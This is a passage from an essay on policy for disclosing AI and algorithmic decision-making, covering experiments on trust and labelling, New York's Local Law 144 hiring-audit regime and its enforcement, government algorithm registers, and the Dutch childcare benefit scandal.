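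Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes two experiments with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent. In one, people listened to the same piece of music, which the researchers attributed either to the film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year student. Mentioning AI harmed the reputation of both. In the other, people assessed an advertising employee who admitted using AI for creative work, denied it, or said nothing. Admitting it harmed the employee's reputation, and denying it was no better for their reputation than saying nothing.

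Carnevale's results suggest that audiences do not reward people for saying they avoided AI. Such a reward might have made people honest about using it, because audiences would gradually learn to suspect anyone who kept quiet, and silence would no longer be an advantage.

A firm's incentive to stay silent about using AI depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a firm loses 18% of its customers' trust by disclosing, as in the investment experiment, and would lose a hypothetical 30% if a journalist exposed it. It then loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above 60% (18 ÷ 30). A lender whose applicants cannot detect its software faces a much smaller chance.

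Other studies have not found that disclosing AI use consistently reduces trust. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026) describes Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha's review of 47 studies about AI in news. The ten that isolated the effect of disclosure showed no consistent loss of trust or credibility. The same article describes an experiment in which strangers sent one another real money after reading a message. People sent just as much when a label disclosed that the writer had used AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust.

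The disagreement probably reflects what the audience expected. A client pays a designer for personal effort, so AI looks like a shortcut, whereas a stranger in a money game only wants to know whether the other person will be fair. Nobody in these experiments was applying for a loan. Lenders might lose less trust than designers, because applicants don't value a clerk's effort in the same way. But most people have never heard that lenders use such software, so finding out might shock them more.

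There is some evidence that disclosing AI use benefits institutions in the long run. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, saying at the outset that AI had written a public health message made the message less credible, and people remembered 17% less of it. But it protected the institution's credibility, which fell substantially if people found out later. This is a good reason for a health department to disclose, since it has to keep the public's trust for decades, but it gives little incentive to a company that expects never to be found out.

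### What people conclude when there is no label

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result for images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe accompanying false claims, but also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made photographs and more sceptical of true claims beside labelled images.

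Partial labelling can therefore both inform people and mislead them. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of the 100 posts in Joan's feed and the platform labels 25 of those. AI then wrote 25 of the 75 unlabelled posts. Before the labels, Joan had an even chance of guessing correctly whether AI wrote a given post. Now, if she assumes that people wrote all the unlabelled posts, she is right about two in three of them, but she will probably feel much surer than that. If the platform labelled 40 of the 50 AI posts, the same assumption would be wrong for one unlabelled post in six.

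The same thing can happen with prices. A New Yorker who knows the law may take a missing notice to mean that everyone pays the same price. Shops that obey the law strengthen this assumption by posting notices, which benefits the shops that break the law.

### Nudges that people know about

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without removing the others. Nudges can still work when people know about them. In 2015, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with one approach already selected. They told people about the preselection, either before or after they filled in the form, and let them revise their answers. Most of the preselection's effect remained. Bruns and colleagues found much the same in 2018 with preselected donations to climate protection. Altendorf, Reggiani and Walkowitz (2017)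 likewise report in *Should I tell you / or should I not?* that being open about a nudge towards disclosing information had a neutral effect.

These results help anyone who wants to use nudges honestly, since a government can explain a nudge without losing much of its effect. But they complicate the case for consent, because nudges still influence people who know about them.

That alone does not make her consent invalid. Someone who buys a ticket for a sad film knows the director means to make her cry, and she still cries. She accepted the influence when she bought the ticket, and she could leave. Susser's definition of manipulation would not cover the film, because the influence is not hidden.

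Permission to influence a choice is different from the choice itself. Suppose a social media company tells Joan, before she joins, that it ranks posts to keep her scrolling, and she joins anyway. She has consented to the ranking. If she then scrolls until two in the morning, it doesn't follow that she wanted to, and the company can't use those hours as evidence that she wants more. It would learn more about her wishes by asking her in the afternoon how long she would like to spend on the feed, and it should then keep to her answer.

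A notice can therefore make consent possible without protecting anyone. The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment knew the chatbot might flatter them, so they could have given valid consent to using it. But a company could not argue that the warning made the flattery harmless.

### What the better notices have in common

The notices that most changed behaviour reached people at the moment of decision. Apple's question appears before tracking starts, and the tags that Smith and colleagues tested appeared beside each manipulative message. The explanation that Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave after the writing task came too late. The successful notices also told people something they did not know, such as a chatbot's goal.

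In the best cases, refusing was easy. A refuse button on the first page of a cookie banner had more effect than any improvement to the wording, and several studies in the *SoK* review found that many wording changes had no significant effect. The best cases also protected people who did nothing. Apple's phones, for example, withhold the advertising identifier until the owner agrees to share it.

Joan's lender could build all of this into its form. Above the submit button, the form could state that software will score her using her credit record and her shopping, and offer two equally prominent buttons, one for the software and one for a staff member. If she chose neither, a staff member would decide. Some applicants would then wait longer for an answer. The lender would also need to make sure that staff did not simply copy the software's score, or the second button would work no better than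 many of the reject buttons that Bouhoula and colleagues tested.

This design works for loans, which people apply for rarely and care about. It works much less well for a feed, because Joan can't stop to consider each post. A single setting that she chose once and the platform had to obey would be closer to what she needs.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most of these failures. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that lawmakers should largely give up requiring disclosure. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, organisations convey it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps usually fails. People dislike making unfamiliar decisions and would rather have advice than data. Simpler notices don't help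 much, because the underlying choices are complicated, and even a short notice competes with all the others people receive. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the state almost nothing and look like action, but such rules can take the place of ones that would protect people better.

Much of the evidence from terms of service and cookie banners supports them. Their argument about competing notices is particularly strong for AI, because organisations use it so widely. If every AI-mediated decision in Joan's week came with a notice, she would see one for each suggestion in her letter and each post in her feed. She would soon stop reading them, and would probably miss the one about her loan.

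A notice may work even if few people read it. The legal scholar Richard Craswell distinguishes between disclosures that help buyers choose and disclosures that give sellers a reason to improve. When American food companies had to list trans fats from 2006, many changed their recipes, which also benefited shoppers who never looked at a label. A lender that had to print "we use your shopping records" on its form might likewise stop using them to avoid embarrassment. This is plausible, but it depends on someone noticing the disclosure, and embarrassment does not seem to have had much effect on the companies in the cookie audits.

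Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it helps people make better decisions. The strongest reply is that consent also depends on who is entitled to decide. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician could not justify her silence by predicting that her patients would choose badly, and evidence that most patients forget what doctors tell them would not have justified it either. If a lender doesn't tell applicants about its software, none of them can consent to it. If it tells them clearly, those who read and understand the notice can consent, and the lender has no right to withhold that chance because others will ignore the notice.

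This reply justifies telling people, but not treating everyone who was told as having agreed. In the hypothetical example, 84% of the people affected never understood the notice, because the organisation didn't provide it, they didn't see it, or it made no sense to them. They still need protection that doesn't depend on reading a notice, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that lawmakers should not offer them a notice instead.

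## Does disclosure to auditors, regulators and the press work better?

People who never read a notice can still benefit if somebody else reads it for them. An auditor can compare thousands of job applications, which no single applicant can do. A regulator can demand documents, and a newspaper can tell a whole country what a system does. But the public then depends on auditors, regulators and journalists getting the right information and acting on it.

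### How published information changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analyses eighteen disclosure policies, including those on company finances, nutrition labels and school report cards. It uses the term "targeted transparency" for policies in which a government makes organisations publish particular facts to achieve a particular aim. For example, a 2010 American law requires calorie counts on menus. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes this as an attempt to get both restaurants and customers to help reduce obesity.

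On this view, a disclosure policy works only if people use the information in decisions they already make. Customers must see it while they are choosing, in a form they can use at once. The business must then notice that customers are choosing differently and connect this with what it published. If it improves, its next disclosure looks better and the customers return. The policy fails if customers never see the information, or if the business loses customers and attributes the loss to something else.

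As with the trans fat labels, not everyone has to read the information for disclosure to work. However, a few businesses bear the cost of disclosing, so they have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions, while the people who benefit each gain only a little and may not know the policy exists.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The model case for this theory was restaurant hygiene. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing each restaurant's latest inspection result as a letter grade. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading.

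Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute the 20% figure. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were falling well before grading began. Southern California had just had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Jin and Leslie's method also detected an almost identical "effect" in the Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grading.

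In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that there was a fall relative to the rest of the state. They conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began four years before the grades were introduced.

New York City introduced restaurant letter grades in 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the change. But the city changed its inspections, fines and training at the same time, and infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties (7.5% a year, against 8.8% in the city). Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters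 benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. As in Los Angeles, the figures can't distinguish that effect from a regional decline with another cause.

There is better evidence that hygiene grades change what people do. Ho and colleagues did not retest Jin and Leslie's findings on how customers respond to scores. In New York, according to an earlier study that Firestone and Hedberg cite, 81% of adults had seen the grades after 18 months, and 88% of those considered them when eating out. That is about 71% of all adults, far more than act on any notice about AI. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second one.

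The grades are only as reliable as the inspections behind them. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, reports Ho's findings that San Diego's grades became inflated and New York's inspectors scored inconsistently.

### What New York employers must publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies a similar idea to hiring software. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. A candidate may ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

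The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination that they should investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

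A good ratio may also hide disparities within individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between results for a single job and results pooled across many. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for clerical ones. Each job has a ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women.

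Missing data can have the same effect. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. If 20 rejected applicants who did not state their sex were women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women, and the ratio is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants like these and found that many of the published tools could fall below 0.8.

### An employer's silence

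For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates as job seekers would. Between October and November 2023 they examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Employers had put these documents in website footers, in FAQs, or among diversity statements and financial reports.

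The study could not establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than the interview would have to publish anything. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the score.

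An employer that has published nothing might not use such a tool at all. It might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have had an audit done and kept the result private. It might also have emailed its notice to candidates, or put the documents where the students did not find them. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation, in which a missing report is not evidence of a breach because outsiders cannot tell which employers had to report.

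On the students' evidence, the share of covered employers that had published their audits could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If none of the 373 employers without a report used a covered tool, every covered employer in the sample had published its audit. If 200 of them did, only 18 of 218 had, or 8%. If all 373 did, the figure was 18 of 391, or 5%.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that did use such tools had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It had complied without publishing anything, and its New York applicants were perhaps better off than applicants who received a notice.

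Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The largest penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the published ratios are probably not typical.

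The audits were still hard to find after the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and collected 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced last year's audit with this year's at the same web address.

### Who checks the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints. In September 2024 it told Columbia News Service that it had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain, so enforcement depended on people already knowing what the law was supposed to tell them.

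In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

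The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality. All 32 had already published an audit, so neither review could have caught a company that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen none whether or not employers were complying. It accepted most of the recommendations but refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about. It may change its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

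The comparison with restaurants suggests what went wrong. A Los Angeles inspector decided which kitchens to inspect and what grade to give them, and the grade hung in the window. A New York employer decides whether the law covers it, chooses and pays its own auditor, and posts the result somewhere on its own website. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If every employer above a certain size had to file a yearly statement with the city, even if it used no such tool, an official could use a list to find those that had broken the rule by not filing.

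### Public lists of government systems

Governments have begun to list their own systems in algorithm registers. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with the public. Hardly any did while the standard was voluntary. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the 12 months since the standard became mandatory for central government departments. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later reported 125, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has collected 136 from 73 public bodies.

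It is harder to say how many records there should be. The government met its target for the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March of that year and excluded the public bodies attached to them. In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had counted at least 55 automated tools in British government, when the official list had fewer than ten. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to game a system.

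The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022. In 2024 the country's Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, including experiments, and only about 5% of these were in the register. Since a 2020 presidential order, American federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI. When the Government Accountability Office checked in 2023, 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, but they do not cover military or intelligence systems, some of which probably have the most serious effects on people.

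All these lists depend on officials to report their own systems. So does New York City's list of its agencies' tools, according to City & State (2026). The Dutch auditors could measure what was missing only because they had the authority to ask.

There is little evidence that the public consults these lists. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 analysis of how far the British records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no figures. On Fung and colleagues' theory, we would expect few readers, because diners see a hygiene card on their way into a restaurant, but people are unlikely to look up a government database before claiming benefits.

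A register is more likely to help people who already look for these systems as part of their work, such as welfare advisers, journalists and members of parliament. It tells them that a system exists, but they may need other powers to learn whether it is fair. In 2024 the Public Law Project used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis that few claimants would have known to request. It showed that software used to pick out Universal Credit claims for fraud checks selected some groups more than others, depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality.

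### Researchers and social media data

Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed researchers to apply to a national regulator for data that large platforms do not publish, such as records of what a ranking system showed to whom. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If it approves them, it orders the platform to hand over the data. The research must concern risks to society, for example to elections or mental health, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

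With this right, researchers could answer questions that users cannot. Joan sees only her own feed, but they could compare the feeds of a million people and find out whether users who had searched for help with gambling were seeing more betting posts. They could also do this without the company's cooperation. Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran experiments on the feeds of Facebook users who had agreed to take part. Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Meta had been making emergency changes to its ordinary ranking at the time, which reduced misinformation in the feeds used for comparison.

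Platforms have been reluctant to help. They already had to give researchers access to publicly visible data, and in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Researchers' right to data covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it would not apply to Joan's lender, and probably not to the company behind her writing assistant.

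### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

A lawyer, journalists and official investigators exposed the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality as a risk indicator. From 2013 the authority used software that gave each application for childcare benefit a risk score and sent the highest-scoring applications to an official for checking. The official did not learn why the software had chosen them. The authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a whole year's benefit or more over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

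The parents received letters demanding money, but the letters did not mention a score. Some who asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that clients of the same childminding agency were in the same trouble, and began challenging the decisions in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then pursued the story using leaked documents, and two members of parliament kept asking questions. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that December that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

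Software was only part of the cause, since harsh rules and officials' own suspicions did much of the damage, and a clerk could have treated the same families as badly. But the case shows why it takes an outside observer to spot a pattern. Each family knew only that it had received a demand, and might have believed that it had made a mistake. González Pérez could see that something was wrong because she had many of the letters.

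The official findings also came about six years after her first cases, and by then some parents had lost their homes. Newspapers are good at exposing a system that ruins people, but they are less likely to notice one that costs a million shoppers £30 each.

### Trusting the people who look

One could object that this replaces the public's consent with trust in experts. Joan would still not have agreed to the software that scores her. She would only have someone else's assurance that it was acceptable, and she could check neither the assurance nor the software.

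New York's experience strengthens this objection. Reviewing the same 32 companies, one public body found a single problem and another found at least 17. Employers there also pay the auditors who judge them. *Null Compliance* cites a study by Duflo and colleagues (2013) of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just inside the legal limit. For half of the factories in an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

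The Gujarat result also suggests a reply. Joan lacks the technical knowledge to judge an audit, but she can find out, perhaps from a newspaper, who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone repeated the work. In New York the Comptroller could correct the department because the 32 audits were public, and anyone who doubts the Comptroller can read them too. It is more reasonable to trust work that others can check than a single expert whose work nobody else sees.

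Experts can supply the facts that democratic authorisation requires, such as how many organisations use a kind of system and whom it treats worse, without deciding anything on the public's behalf. Dutch voters had such facts when they voted in March 2021, two months after the government fell over the childcare benefits scandal. They again made the prime minister's party the largest in parliament. They may have chosen badly, or been voting about the pandemic, but they knew about the scandal and could have chosen otherwise.

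New York's council cannot yet tell from the published audits how many employers use hiring software, whether the tools have become fairer, or whether its own law has made any difference. It would lack those facts if it voted on whether to keep the law, tighten it or ban some of the tools.
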